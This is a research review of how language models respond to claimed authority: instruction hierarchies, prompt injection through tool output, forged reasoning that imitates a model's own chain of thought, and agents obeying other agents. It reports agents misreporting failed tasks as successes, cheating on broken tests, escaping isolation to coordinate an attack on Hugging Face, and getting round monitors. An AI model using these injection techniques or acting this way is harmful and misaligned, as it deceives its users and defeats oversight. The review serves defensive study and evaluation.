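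Gemma-4 is an exception in the trivia experiment. Adding the authority direction flipped 10.6% of its answers in one run but only 1.7% in a repeat, and removing the direction barely helped. The direction was almost the same whether Kumar and Chopra fitted it on right or wrong endorsements, and it closely matched the difference between prompts with and without a source note. They conclude that the direction represents an endorsement and its strength but doesn't control whether the model follows the endorsement.

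### The missing test for another AI

None of these directions measures trust in another AI. The assistant direction concerns a model's own persona, not how the model treats another assistant's claims.

The closest work, *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026), studied debates between copies of three small models. The researchers described the agent behind a message as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, and could tell the two descriptions apart fairly well from Qwen3.5-9B's activations. Yet calling the agent a professor multiplied the odds that the model would adopt the agent's answer over its own earlier one by only 1.08 in Qwen and 1.01 in Llama, and by 2.2 in Gemma. As with Gemma-4 in the trivia experiment, a model can represent a source's status without relying on it much.

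Batra and colleagues also relabelled a peer's message as the reading model's own earlier response, without changing the text. This multiplied the odds in favour of the message's answer by 2.1 in Qwen, 3.0 in Llama and 3.7 in Gemma. The models therefore give another agent's text less weight than their own, but the experiment doesn't show whether they give it less weight than a human expert's.

Peer messages often change a model's answer before it writes any reasoning. Researchers stopped agents at that point and asked for an answer. Among agents that later changed their answers in a debate, 49% to 65% already gave the new one, compared with 13% to 35% of those that changed their answers while reconsidering alone. Much of the reasoning that follows may therefore justify a decision the agent has already made.

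*Not Just RLHF* (2026) located this kind of influence by copying activations between runs. The average probability of the correct answer was 0.18 when all the peers gave the same wrong answer and 0.84 when one peer argued for the correct answer. Copying the activations of layers 14 to 18 from the runs with the dissenting peer into the runs with unanimous peers raised the probability from 0.18 to 0.60. This identifies layers that carry peer pressure, but the experiment had no expert for comparison, so it can't show whether authority acts through them too.

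What a model learns about trusting one kind of source may affect how it treats others. In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) learned adjustments that raise or lower a model's trust in its user, then also applied them to tool results. In one example, lowering trust stopped an agent from obeying a planted instruction to send money. This doesn't establish that models normally use the same trust signal for users and tools, because the researchers applied the adjustment directly to the tool results.

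They also found that adjustments fitted on the user's message and on the assistant's reply had similar effects even though they pointed in quite different directions. In the trivia experiment, nearly parallel directions had different effects. Researchers would therefore learn little about whether a model treats experts and AIs alike from the angle between an "expert" direction and an "AI" direction, and would need to remove each direction and measure what changes.

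Kumar and Chopra's method could compare deference to experts with deference to AIs by adding the note "According to another AI model, the answer is X". If removing the source direction also stopped models from following this note, experts and AIs would probably influence them through much the same signal. Otherwise, trust in an AI would depend partly on a separate signal. A patch from "another AI model" to "a verified AI system" could then test whether a claim of expertise changes a model's state in the same way for an AI as for a person.

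## Can a claim of authority outweigh the ranking of sources a model was trained to follow?

Developers train models to rank instructions by the channel they come through, so a user who claims to be an administrator should still have only a user's authority. Models from 2024 often ignored that ranking, and a sentence saying which instruction had priority influenced them more than the channels did. Models tested in 2026 followed the ranking much more often. But a claim of authority can still bypass the ranking when a higher-ranked rule depends on who is asking.

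### How developers train the ranking

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) that models often gave text from a stranger's web page the same priority as the developer's system prompt. They compared this to a computer that runs every program with full access to the machine. They ranked system messages highest, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs and then tool outputs.

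Under the ranking, a model should still follow instructions from a lower-ranked source if they are compatible with those from a higher-ranked one. If the system prompt sets up a car-sales assistant and the user asks it to speak Spanish, the model should follow both instructions. If the user tells it to become a gardening helper, the model should ignore the request, or refuse if it can't otherwise continue.

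Wallace and colleagues made different training examples for compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" into parts, put the parts in different channels, and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. They treated every instruction in a web search result as conflicting, so a claim of authority on a web page could not change the answer the model was supposed to give.

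They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and compared it with a similar model that had not seen these examples. The training improved resistance to attacks by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data. In one example, a user's message contained a fake system note that described the user as authorised. The comparison model revealed a secret password, and the trained one refused. Training also worked much better than a system prompt that explained the ranking. But the trained model was more likely than the comparison model to refuse harmless requests that looked like attacks or asked about its system prompt.

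*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that published training methods use at most three or four levels of instruction priority. It proposes five and treats violations of the highest levels as the most severe.

### The rules OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI calls its ranking the chain of command. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has an authority level. A university guide, UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, lists the levels in the December 2025 edition as root, system, developer and user.

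OpenAI's Model Spec has ranked tool outputs below users since its first edition. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes a rule from that edition that any instructions in quoted text, attached files or tool outputs "MUST be treated as information rather than instructions to follow". Anthropic has a similar rule for Claude.

Both companies base another model's authority on its role, so the same request can have a user's authority or none, depending on how the application delivers it.

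### When a rule depends on who is asking

Kariyappa and Suh give a precise version of the ranking. Every message has a level, with the system prompt above the user, the user above the earlier conversation, and the conversation above tool outputs. An instruction counts unless one from a higher level conflicts with it:

active instructions = {i : no instruction j with level(j) > level(i) conflicts with i}

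The level comes from the channel, so a claim of rank inside the message should add nothing.

But the claim can affect whether two instructions conflict at all. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a rule against revealing a token unless the administrator asks. Suppose that rule is in the system prompt, and a user who claims to be the administrator asks for the token. Revealing it breaks the rule only if the claim is false. The ranking can't settle whether the claim is true, so the model has to judge that before it can tell whether the instructions conflict.

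In such cases, compliance depends on what the model believes, and source labels can change that. Reynolds distinguishes which source is entitled to direct an action from what changes the model's response. An impostor who gets the token has changed the response without being entitled to direct the action. A developer could prevent this by checking the user's login in software and putting the result in the system prompt, which the user can't edit.

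### Ten sentences or five?

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the ranking with conflicting instructions that didn't involve identity or danger. For example, the system message might contain an instruction to write at least ten sentences, and the user's message an instruction to write fewer than five. They combined 100 ordinary writing tasks with six such pairs of instructions and put each instruction in the system message once, which made 1,200 prompts. A program then checked which instruction each answer satisfied.

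The six models satisfied a single formatting instruction 75% to 91% of the time. When the system message and the user gave conflicting instructions, the models satisfied only the system message's instruction 9.6% to 45.8% of the time on average. Each instruction was in the system message for half of the prompts, so a model that ignored the source and always satisfied exactly one instruction would score 50%. All six averaged less than that, so they often favoured the user's instruction or satisfied neither.

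The user's instruction also had the advantages of coming last and being in the same message as the writing task, unlike the system's instruction. A bias toward recent text could explain some of these low scores. Models were also biased toward some outputs, such as lowercase over capitals, and these biases could override instructions from either source.

The two OpenAI models did best, which Geng and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's hierarchy training. GPT-4o mentioned the conflict in just 12% of its answers. In those answers, it followed only the user's instruction less than 1% of the time, but it satisfied neither instruction about half the time.

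The table gives the share of answers that satisfied only the higher-priority instruction. The researchers also tried stating the priority in words, and the last column shows those results. They labelled the instructions "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and added a sentence to the user's message saying which to follow if the two conflicted.

| Model | System message alone | System message with "You must always follow this constraint" | Priority stated in the user's message, with labels |
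|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.1% | 11.8% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 10.8% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.2% | 31.7% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3% | 32.6% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.7% | 49.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 63.8% | 75.1% |

An explicit priority in the user's message beat the system channel by 28 to 66 percentage points. The models could therefore apply a ranking stated in the prompt, but they didn't reliably infer one from the role tags.

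Training didn't easily fix this. When Geng and colleagues trained the small Llama model on four kinds of conflict and tested it on the other two, the gains were inconsistent. Wallace and colleagues had found that training generalised much better, but they used a different model and a far more elaborate set of training examples.

### Chief executives, journals and majorities

A later version of *Control Illusion* adds the finding that appeals to authority, expertise and consensus influenced the models more than system and user roles did.

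Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, describes the three framings. The prompts attributed the conflicting instructions to a chief executive and an intern, to the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or to a majority and a minority of people. All the instructions were in the user's message.

This supports the idea that models respond strongly to claimed authority, but it doesn't show that a claim of authority overrides the system prompt. The chief executive's instruction conflicted with an intern's, and both came through the same channel. In the other condition, a system instruction conflicted with an instruction from a user who claimed no special rank. The experiment tested the two rankings in separate prompts, so it never set a claim of authority against the priority of a system instruction.

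The social framings also stated in words which instruction had priority, whereas the plain system condition relied on role tags. Naming "Constraint 1" as the priority also helped a great deal, even though it didn't appeal to anyone's authority. The chief executive framing may have worked better than the system channel partly because it stated the priority explicitly or put both instructions side by side.

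A direct test would put a rule in the system message and a conflicting request in the user's message, then vary only the request's label. The request could be unlabelled or attributed to an intern, a chief executive or another AI model. If models broke the rule more often when the request was attributed to the chief executive, claimed authority would be outweighing the system message's priority over the user's message. Results for the AI label would show whether attributing the request to another model has the same effect.

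### Two kinds of conflict inside one model

Zeng looked for the difference inside Llama 3.1 8B, one of the six models from the formatting experiment. The expanded dataset had 120,000 prompts, with conflicts between system and user instructions and within each of the three social pairs. Zeng trained probes on the model's activations just before it began its answer, to predict whether it would follow the higher-ranked instruction, the lower-ranked one or neither. The probes predicted the outcome well from about the tenth of the model's 32 layers.

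The probe directions for the three social conflicts were similar to one another but nearly perpendicular to the direction for conflicts between system and user messages. This suggests that Llama represents a conflict between channels differently from a conflict between social ranks. However, Kumar and Chopra's trivia experiment showed that angles between probe directions are weak evidence of separate processes.

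A second analysis estimated how much each instruction contributed, through the model's attention, to the first word of the answer. If the higher-ranked instruction contributes C₁ and the lower-ranked one C₂, the higher-ranked instruction's share is

S₁ = C₁/(C₁ + C₂)

and S₂ is the rest. Zeng counted a conflict as detected when the two shares had opposite signs.

| Conflict | Higher-ranked share at least as large | Shares had opposite signs | Higher-ranked share positive, when signs differed |
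|---|---|---|---|
| System and user | 6.5% | 25.6% | 10.9% |
| Majority and minority | 71.0% | 16.4% | 71.7% |

The paper describes the last column as a share of all prompts, but it must be a share of the cases with opposite signs, since 71.7% is larger than 16.4%. On this reading, Llama registered a conflict more often between system and user than between a majority and a minority, but it usually followed the user. In the majority-minority conflicts, it usually followed the majority.

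The measure has two weaknesses. The first word of an answer reveals little about whether the answer will have 300 words or fewer than 50. The shares can also be misleading when the total is negative. If the higher-ranked instruction contributes +1 and the lower-ranked one −3, the total is −2, so their shares are −0.5 and 1.5. The lower-ranked instruction gets the larger share even though it pushed against the chosen word. The large gap in the first column is still consistent with Llama's behavior, because Llama satisfied only the system's instruction 6.8% of the time in the basic test.

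Zeng also tried to make the model defer to the system prompt as it does to majorities. Zeng computed a direction from the average difference between activations in the two kinds of conflict, then added it while the model answered a question about the capital of China. Adding the direction shortened the answer when the system prompt called for fewer than five words and the user asked for more than 30. It also shortened the answer when Zeng swapped the two instructions, although this now meant disobeying the system prompt.

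Zeng interprets this as stronger instruction following, regardless of who gives the instruction. A simpler explanation is that the direction shortened answers, as a random direction also did in the first case. Under either interpretation, the direction didn't make Llama follow the system prompt.

### How well do newer models keep to the ranking?

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) provides a much broader test. The researchers, who work at the security company HiddenLayer, ran 32 model configurations through 2,323 conflicts. Some conflicts set a user's request against the system prompt. The rest put an unauthorised instruction in a tool's output, such as an email, a product description or a file in a code repository. In some of these, the model worked as an agent whose actions had lasting effects within the test.

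When instructions conflicted, models followed the system prompt over the user 84.6% of the time on average, and the user's task over a tool's output 69.6% of the time. They passed about 97% of the tests that had no conflict, so a general inability to do the tasks explains little of the shortfall. The last two columns below show how much a detailed warning about injected instructions helped.

| Model | System over user | User over tool, all tests | User over tool, no warning | User over tool, detailed warning |
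|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% | 84.2% | 99.5% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% | 61.4% | 83.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% | 31.0% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% | 28.6% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| All 32 configurations | 84.6% | 69.6% | 63.4% | 76.2% |

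Grok seems able to separate tool outputs from instructions but often doesn't until the system prompt asks it to. Qwen almost always followed the tool's instruction, even after a detailed warning. Models therefore differ greatly in how well they follow the ranking, and a model that scores well when the conflicting instructions come from users may still score poorly when they come from tools.

The tests also suggest that whether a model follows an instruction depends on its content as well as its source. Models resisted instructions to close other customers' support tickets 94% of the time, but resisted instructions to change the answer's language only 46% of the time and instructions to misreport the tool's information only 45% of the time. Harmlessness may explain the low rate for language changes, but it can't explain the low rate for misreporting.

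These scores are far higher than the 2025 scores, even for formatting rules, where the newer models followed the system prompt 84.5% of the time. Better training is a likely reason, but the tests also differ. Many of the newer system prompts forbid something outright, and the strictest tell the model to ignore attempts to override them. In a matched set of direct requests, adding that instruction and related safeguards raised the average from 78.3% to 93.2%.

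McCauley and colleagues varied how strict the system prompt was, how the user phrased the request and how the tool's instruction was presented. They didn't systematically vary the rank that a user or tool claimed, so their results measure how strong the ranking is but not how much a claim of authority weakens it.

Their results and Kumar and Chopra's together show that a model can resist instructions yet still give way to claims. The "verified source" note overturned many of GPT-5.4's correct trivia answers and most of Grok 4.20's. Yet GPT-5.4 kept to the ranking in more than 97% of the conflicts here, and Grok upheld the system prompt against users 92.7% of the time. The two experiments may have used different settings for these models, but the pattern makes sense if the models have learned that a credible source doesn't automatically have the right to give orders. Such models would be most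 vulnerable when a rule depends on a fact about the person asking, as with the administrator's token.

### Where the ranking breaks down

A model can fail to follow the ranking for several reasons, and a claim of authority would affect only some of them. Kariyappa and Suh divide the process into three steps: finding the relevant instructions, deciding which one takes precedence, and writing an answer that follows that decision. Mistaking a message's source or rank is a failure of the second step, where a false claim of authority would most naturally cause errors. Their categories don't separate this mistake from other errors about precedence.

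Researchers examined the written reasoning of Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 after each violation. They inserted up to eight harmless exchanges between the system's instruction and the conflicting request to make the instruction harder to find.

Longer conversations generally led to more violations. With no added exchanges, Qwen mostly identified both formatting instructions but chose the wrong one. As the conversation grew, it more often failed to mention the system's instruction. On safety rules, such as protecting a password, Qwen still mostly chose the wrong instruction, while Claude usually reasoned correctly and then broke the rule in its answer. In one example of the latter failure, a model noted that its answer must not contain a secret code, then revealed the code while rewriting its system instructions as a sketch of a program.

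A smaller test shows that a model can stop putting the system prompt above the user within eight exchanges. The system prompt told Gemma to respond only in English, and the user later asked it to rewrite an answer in French. Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time after one inserted exchange and never after eight. The same Gemma model upheld the system prompt in 95.6% of the HiddenLayer tests, which had only one user message each. The English rule was also one line in a longer system prompt, which may have made Gemma less likely to follow it.

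Yet when the researchers asked Gemma whether the request conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, it answered almost perfectly at every length. They used this ability to build two monitors that needed no extra training. In the first, a second copy of the model checked the conversation for conflicts while the original worked on its answer. In the second, the model reviewed its finished draft and rewrote it if necessary. The second monitor increased the typical response time by 48%, compared with 17% for the first, but it could also catch an answer that contradicted correct reasoning.

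In long conversations with formatting conflicts, reviewing drafts cut violations by 81% to 99% in Gemma, Claude and GPT-5.3. The monitors were less effective against an attacker that could see each answer and try again up to eight times. The better monitor cut successful attacks on GPT-5.3 by 45%, and the gains for Claude were smaller. In almost all the attacks that got past the first monitor, that monitor had detected the conflict and warned the model, but the model followed the lower-ranked instruction anyway.

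## Do agents carry out requests from other agents that they refuse from users?

Some agents have run a harmful command for another agent after refusing it from a user, but no experiment shows that they did so because the sender was an AI. In the clearest example, the sending agent acted as a manager, and its request was worded differently from the user's. When researchers changed little more than the stated identity of the user, models refused AI agents more often than they refused people.

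### One harmful command, three routes

In mid-2025, security researchers tested whether 18 models would run a harmful command on a computer. In one version, the user sent the command directly. In another, the user asked an innocent question, and to answer it the agent retrieved a document with the command hidden in it. In a third, one agent read the document and passed the command to a second agent, which had access to the computer.

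Seventeen of the 18 models ran the command when a user requested it, 15 when it appeared in a document, and all 18 when another agent requested it. The researchers concluded that models apply different security rules to other agents than to people, perhaps because safety training mostly covers requests from people.

One model, Llama 4, accounts for the gap between users and agents in these figures. Because 94.4% of models already obeyed the user, the figure for agents could be at most 5.6 points higher.

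The counting rule also hides differences between models. The researchers tried six versions of the prompt up to three times each and called a model vulnerable if it ran the command even once. If a model runs the command with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it counts as vulnerable after 18 attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^18

This is 60% for a model that obeys 5% of the time, and 95% for one that obeys 15% of the time. A fairly cautious model would therefore usually get the same label as a completely obedient one.

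The researchers also published the result for each version of the prompt. The table below gives the share of versions that led a model to run the command.

| Models | From a user | From a document | From another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 74% | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 8% | 75% |
| The other 14 | 88% | 73% | 83% |

In this experiment, whether a request came from a user or another agent mainly affected the most cautious models. The four models in the second row, which refused users most often, were three times as likely to run the command for another agent as for a user. Choosing them for those refusals exaggerates the difference somewhat, but it is too large to dismiss. The other 14 models were slightly less likely to obey an agent than a user. One version of DeepSeek-R1, for example, ran the command for a user with all six prompts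 but for another agent with only four.

### The sender was also a manager

The routes differed in more than who sent the request. The receiving agent's system prompt said that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations, and its only job was to carry out their instructions. So although the sending agent was also an AI, it had the position of a user or a manager rather than a peer.

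That position could matter whoever holds it, since harmful requests in Vijjini and colleagues' role-plays were also more successful when the requester had a higher rank. The receiving agent's role may explain why it obeyed, but it should have refused, because even a user's authority doesn't cover a command like this one.

The user's message and the document also surrounded the command with text pressing the model to obey, whereas the sending agent passed on only the command. The four cautious models refused the user 18 times across the six prompts, and each time they identified the command as malicious. The pressure may have helped them recognize it by making the request look suspicious. If so, they might also have obeyed a user who sent only the command, but the researchers didn't test that.

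A follow-up test makes it less likely that the models trust other agents in general. The researchers gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a tool meant for one narrow job. All three still ran the harmful command when it came from a user or a document, but none did when it came from another agent. The receiving agent took the one detail its tool needed from the message and ignored the rest. With a more flexible tool, all three obeyed the other agent again.

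The researchers' explanation is that models treat having a tool as permission to use it. In the main test, five models ran the command for a user even though they recognised it as malicious. This explanation doesn't require any special trust in AI senders.

### Changing who the user claims to be

In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) came much closer to changing only the sender. They wrote requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else, such as winning a promotion that would displace a superior. They then rewrote each request so that the user claimed to be an AI agent, changing as little else as possible. They sent both versions to 24 models as ordinary user messages, so the channel stayed the same. They used 504 pairs of these requests, plus 192 control pairs that involved no power but that a cautious assistant might decline, such as requests for dark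 fiction.

Models refused the AI agent more often than a human in every category. The last column below applies each odds ratio to a request that a model would refuse from a human 20% of the time.

| Request | Odds of refusing an agent, relative to a human | Refusal rate for an agent, if 20% for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Gain power without taking it from anyone | 2.01 | 33% |
| Take power from someone without gaining it | 2.24 | 36% |
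| Gain power by taking it from someone | 2.13 | 35% |
| Control requests | 1.43 | 26% |

Models sometimes treated the two versions of a power request differently, and in those cases they refused the agent 71% to 76% of the time. The bias against agents on these requests was stronger in more capable models.

An AI that wants power for itself is alarming for reasons unrelated to whether models trust AI senders, so the control requests are a better guide to how models treat agents in general. The smaller odds ratio for those requests suggests that models are slightly reluctant to help other agents. This is consistent with how models often give little weight to factual claims labelled as coming from an AI.

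The experiment has little in common with a team of agents at work. The models answered a single message, had no tools and replied without reasoning first. The agents making the requests asked on their own behalf, while an agent in a team usually passes on part of a larger job. Martorell and colleagues acknowledge that models might respond differently to an agent that acts through tools.

The direction of the bias may also depend on the request. Martorell and colleagues cite work by El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, who report that models leak more personal data to agents than to humans. This may be because passing data to another program looks like a routine step in a job, whereas helping a program gain power does not.

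### People with no authority are often obeyed too

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, found that agents often aren't more careful with people who have no right to direct them than with other agents. We would expect them to be more careful if they obeyed other agents because they trust AI. Lia and Dipta gave 16 models everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as changing the user's payment account password to one the user had chosen. In some runs, one of the user's contacts had sent a message that contradicted the user, for example by telling the agent to use a different password.

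Agents that read such a message followed it in 46% of runs. They followed it at similar rates whoever sent it, and about as often when the change moved money or credentials as when it was easy to reverse. About half of the agents that read the message acted on it and then told the user the task had succeeded.

| Model | Tasks completed with no conflicting message | Tasks completed with one |
|---|---|---|
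| Claude Fable 5.1 | 97% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92% | 25% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91% | 67% |

These losses are surprising because Claude Opus 4.6 always kept to the user's task in McCauley and colleagues' tests, despite unauthorised instructions in a tool's output. The difference may depend on whether the instructions relate to the task. Lia and Dipta also planted text that asked for something unrelated, and agents that read it obeyed in only 20% of runs. An agent that is already changing a password can mistake a message about that password for an update to its task.

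The set-up probably made that mistake easier, because in most scenarios the user had asked the agent to read their texts or emails, which an agent could take as a hint that the messages mattered. But the user had also stated the requirement that the message contradicted, so the agent had enough information to decline.

A request from another agent in the same system is also usually relevant to the agent's work, because the agents share a job. An agent that acts on almost any plausible request about its work would therefore obey other agents even if it trusted them no more than it trusts people. This experiment only tested requests from people, and Lia and Dipta leave requests from AI agents to future work.

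### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair test would send an identically worded request through the same channel each time. It would independently vary whether the sender is a person or an AI and whether the sender has the authority to direct the receiver.

| | May give the receiver work | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The user | A contact who sends an email |
| AI agent | An orchestrating agent, which assigns work to others | An equal agent on the same team |

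Comparing the table's rows would show the effect of the sender being an AI, and comparing its columns would show the effect of the sender having authority. The experiment with 18 models compared a human and an AI sender who both had authority, but it also changed the wording of the request and the receiver's instructions. In *PowerBench*, the AI agent wrote as the user, so its requests also carried authority. The contacts' messages came from humans without authority. None of the three tested a request from an AI agent with no authority over the receiver.

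A fair comparison would also have to keep the receiver's instructions the same, including any statements about trust. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), one agent asked another for sensitive information in 1,488 chains of interaction. The risk of exposing that information rose with the level of trust the researchers set between the agents. If the receiver's prompt describes a fellow agent as a trusted colleague but doesn't mention the user, that description could account for the whole difference in how the receiver treats their requests.

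The test should also use requests that a model refuses from a user about half the time, so that compliance can rise or fall. Using only requests that nearly every model obeys would recreate the ceiling effect in the 18-model experiment. With a refusal rate near half, detecting a 10-point difference would take about 390 independent attempts per sender, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

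### How equal agents influence each other

Agents of equal rank can also influence one another without asking for anything. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested this with 420 teams, each with three copies of one of seven models. Each agent had its own coding task with five tests, one of which contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass them all only by cheating. Each agent was told in its prompt that it had already failed three times and that it should work alone and not discuss its task.

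The researchers controlled a fourth team member with no authority over the others. In some teams, it posted that it had cheated and that everyone did so when tests were broken. In others, it posted that it had left the bad test failing and explained why in its report. In the rest, it stayed silent.

| The fourth agent | Agents that cheated | Odds ratio against silence |
|---|---|---|
| Said it had cheated | 66.2% | 1.96 |
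| Stayed silent | 62.9% | – |
| Said it had reported the problem | 55.7% | 0.35 |

A peer's honest message had a larger effect than a dishonest one. Out of about 420 agents in each condition, the honest message prevented roughly 30 from cheating, while the dishonest message led about 14 more to cheat.

The published odds ratios suggest much larger effects than the percentages, which give odds ratios of 1.16 and 0.74. The published figures presumably compare agents within the same model, and Ozer and colleagues found that peers influenced only models that had not already settled on what to do. In their earlier work, two of the seven models never cheated and one always did. If peers didn't influence those three here either, the average change in the other four was 1.75 times as large as the table shows.

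Agents also repeated the peer's excuse that cheating was normal. Among those that cheated, 13.7% made this claim after reading the dishonest message, compared with 3.4% when the fourth agent was silent. Some presented cheating as the team's own norm. This goes beyond copying a technique, but an agent that had already decided to cheat might just have found the excuse useful.

The experiment shows that an agent can influence other agents of equal status, but it had no human teammate for comparison, so it doesn't show whether those agents would have ignored the same message from a person.

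### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated how the agents had worked together. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

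The agents clearly cooperated on a large scale without permission, so influence between peers is a practical concern. It is harder to tell how much of the cooperation came from trust. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Agents that shared this aim had reason to use one another's findings, just as they might have used a helpful web page. Agents built on the same or similar models could also have reached the same plan separately.

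About 500 agents on the board did not join, so reading other agents' messages did not recruit everyone. These agents may have rejected the plan, but they may also have been busy with something else, missed the relevant messages or run out of time.

The order of events in each agent's log would help to separate these explanations. An agent that was already planning an attack before it opened the board needed no persuading, but if an agent changed its plans right after reading a message, the message probably influenced it. Researchers could estimate the board's effect more directly by rerunning the evaluation in a sealed environment and giving only half the agents access to the board. To test whether the agents trusted AI senders in particular, researchers would also have to post some of the same messages under a human colleague's name.

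Telling agents that someone is watching may not discourage this kind of exchange. Ozer and colleagues told half of their teams that a human auditor read the team chat, and those teams broke the rule against discussing their tasks twice as often as the other teams.

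## How do injected commands borrow authority?

A command planted in a web page or an email reaches an agent as tool output, the channel with the least authority. It often succeeds because the model treats it as coming from someone who ranks higher, usually the user. Planted text can cause this mistake by looking and sounding like a user's message, or by claiming to come from the user. There is less evidence that claiming authority works better than other kinds of persuasion. A model that refuses a planted command may still believe a false statement that came with it.

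### Measuring who the model registers as speaking

An agent that obeys a planted command may have mistaken the command for the user's, or it may have recognised it as tool output and obeyed anyway. The agent's behaviour doesn't show which happened, so Ye and colleagues built role probes to distinguish the two. A role probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations for one token to estimate which role the model assigns to that token.

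Ordinary conversations would make poor training data, because text inside user tags also tends to sound like a user. A probe might learn to spot questions instead of tags. The researchers therefore took 250 passages of web text for each model and put each passage inside the tags of five roles: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's private reasoning. All five copies had the same words, so the probe could tell them apart only by the tags' effect on the activations. For a token with activations h, the probe's score for role r is

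P(r) = e^(w_r·h + b_r) / Σ e^(w_k·h + b_k)

where the sum covers all the roles, and training sets the weights w and the offset b for each. The scores add up to 1.

The probes had learned only from tags, but they also responded to style. In one conversation about gardening, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags. Ye and colleagues also tested four models on 200 real conversations, moving the users' text into tool tags, where an injected command would appear to an agent. The moved text still scored 76% to 88% as user text and at most 20% as tool text.

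Ye and colleagues conclude that tags and style feed the same internal signal and that style usually has more influence. The second claim is well supported for the signal the probes measure, but a model may also record the true tag somewhere the probes don't measure. Kumar and Chopra's trivia experiment showed that a small part of an activation can have a large effect on behaviour, so a high user score doesn't prove that the model no longer represents the true tag.

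Position also affects these scores. In gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with public weights, early text scored highly as system text even without tags, while a correctly tagged system prompt placed 100 tokens into the conversation scored only 5%. The researchers also reused 160 conflicts between system and user instructions from *Control Illusion*. The ratio of system score to user score predicted, with an AUC of 0.74, which instruction the model would follow. AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Prompt length had an AUC of only 0.59.

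### Imitating the model's own reasoning

A model normally acts on its own reasoning without checking who wrote it, so attackers can benefit from imitating that reasoning. Ye and colleagues had a second model write fake reasoning in the target model's style, then added it to harmful requests. Six OpenAI models complied with 0% to 4% of the requests on their own. When the fake reasoning was included, the GPT-5 models complied with 17% to 52%, and the other three with more than 80%.

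The argument in the forged text hardly mattered. Absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. Keeping the argument but removing the style of the model's reasoning cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, this change also lowered the forged text's reasoning score from 79% to 29%. Before the change, the forged text had scored higher than the model's genuine reasoning, which averaged 68%.

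Forged reasoning also worked through a web page. When the page contained an ordinary command to upload a file of secrets, most of the models obeyed in 0% to 2% of trials, although gpt-oss-20b obeyed in 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to 56% to 70% for every model.

These results show that style affects obedience. They are weaker evidence that role confusion is the reason, because the researchers changed the text, and a plainer style might lower the score and the obedience separately. A stronger test would be to delete the reasoning signal from the activations while leaving the text alone, as Kumar and Chopra did for "verified source" notes.

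### One command, different claimed speakers

Attackers can also name a speaker in the planted text. Ye and colleagues tested this by writing 212 frames around one command to upload a file of passwords. Some frames named the speaker in plain words, others copied the message formats of various chat models, and 30 gave no role. The researchers hid the framed commands in Wikipedia pages that gpt-oss-20b had to summarise, and ran 1,000 trials. They calculated the user score from the words of the command alone, which were the same in every trial.

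Frames that named the user made up 24% of the set but all of the 5% with the highest user scores. The agent obeyed 2% of the commands in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest.

The frames differ in format as well as in the speaker they name, so this comparison doesn't isolate the claim. A regression in the paper's appendix comes closer. It estimates the log-odds of success from the command's user score u and the role its frame declares:

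log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01u + d

Here d is 0.84 if the frame names the user, 0 if it names the assistant and −0.64 if it names a tool. Among commands with the same user score, the odds of success were 2.3 times as high when the frame named the user as when it named the assistant, and 4.4 times as high as when it named a tool. The next table gives the success rates calculated from the equation for three example scores.

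| User score of the command | Frame names a tool | Frame names the assistant | Frame names the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 10% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 28% | 47% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 56% | 75% |

The order matches the instruction hierarchy, in which users outrank the assistant and the assistant outranks tools. A declaration's effect is probably larger than each row shows, because naming the user also tends to raise the user score, which moves the command down the table.

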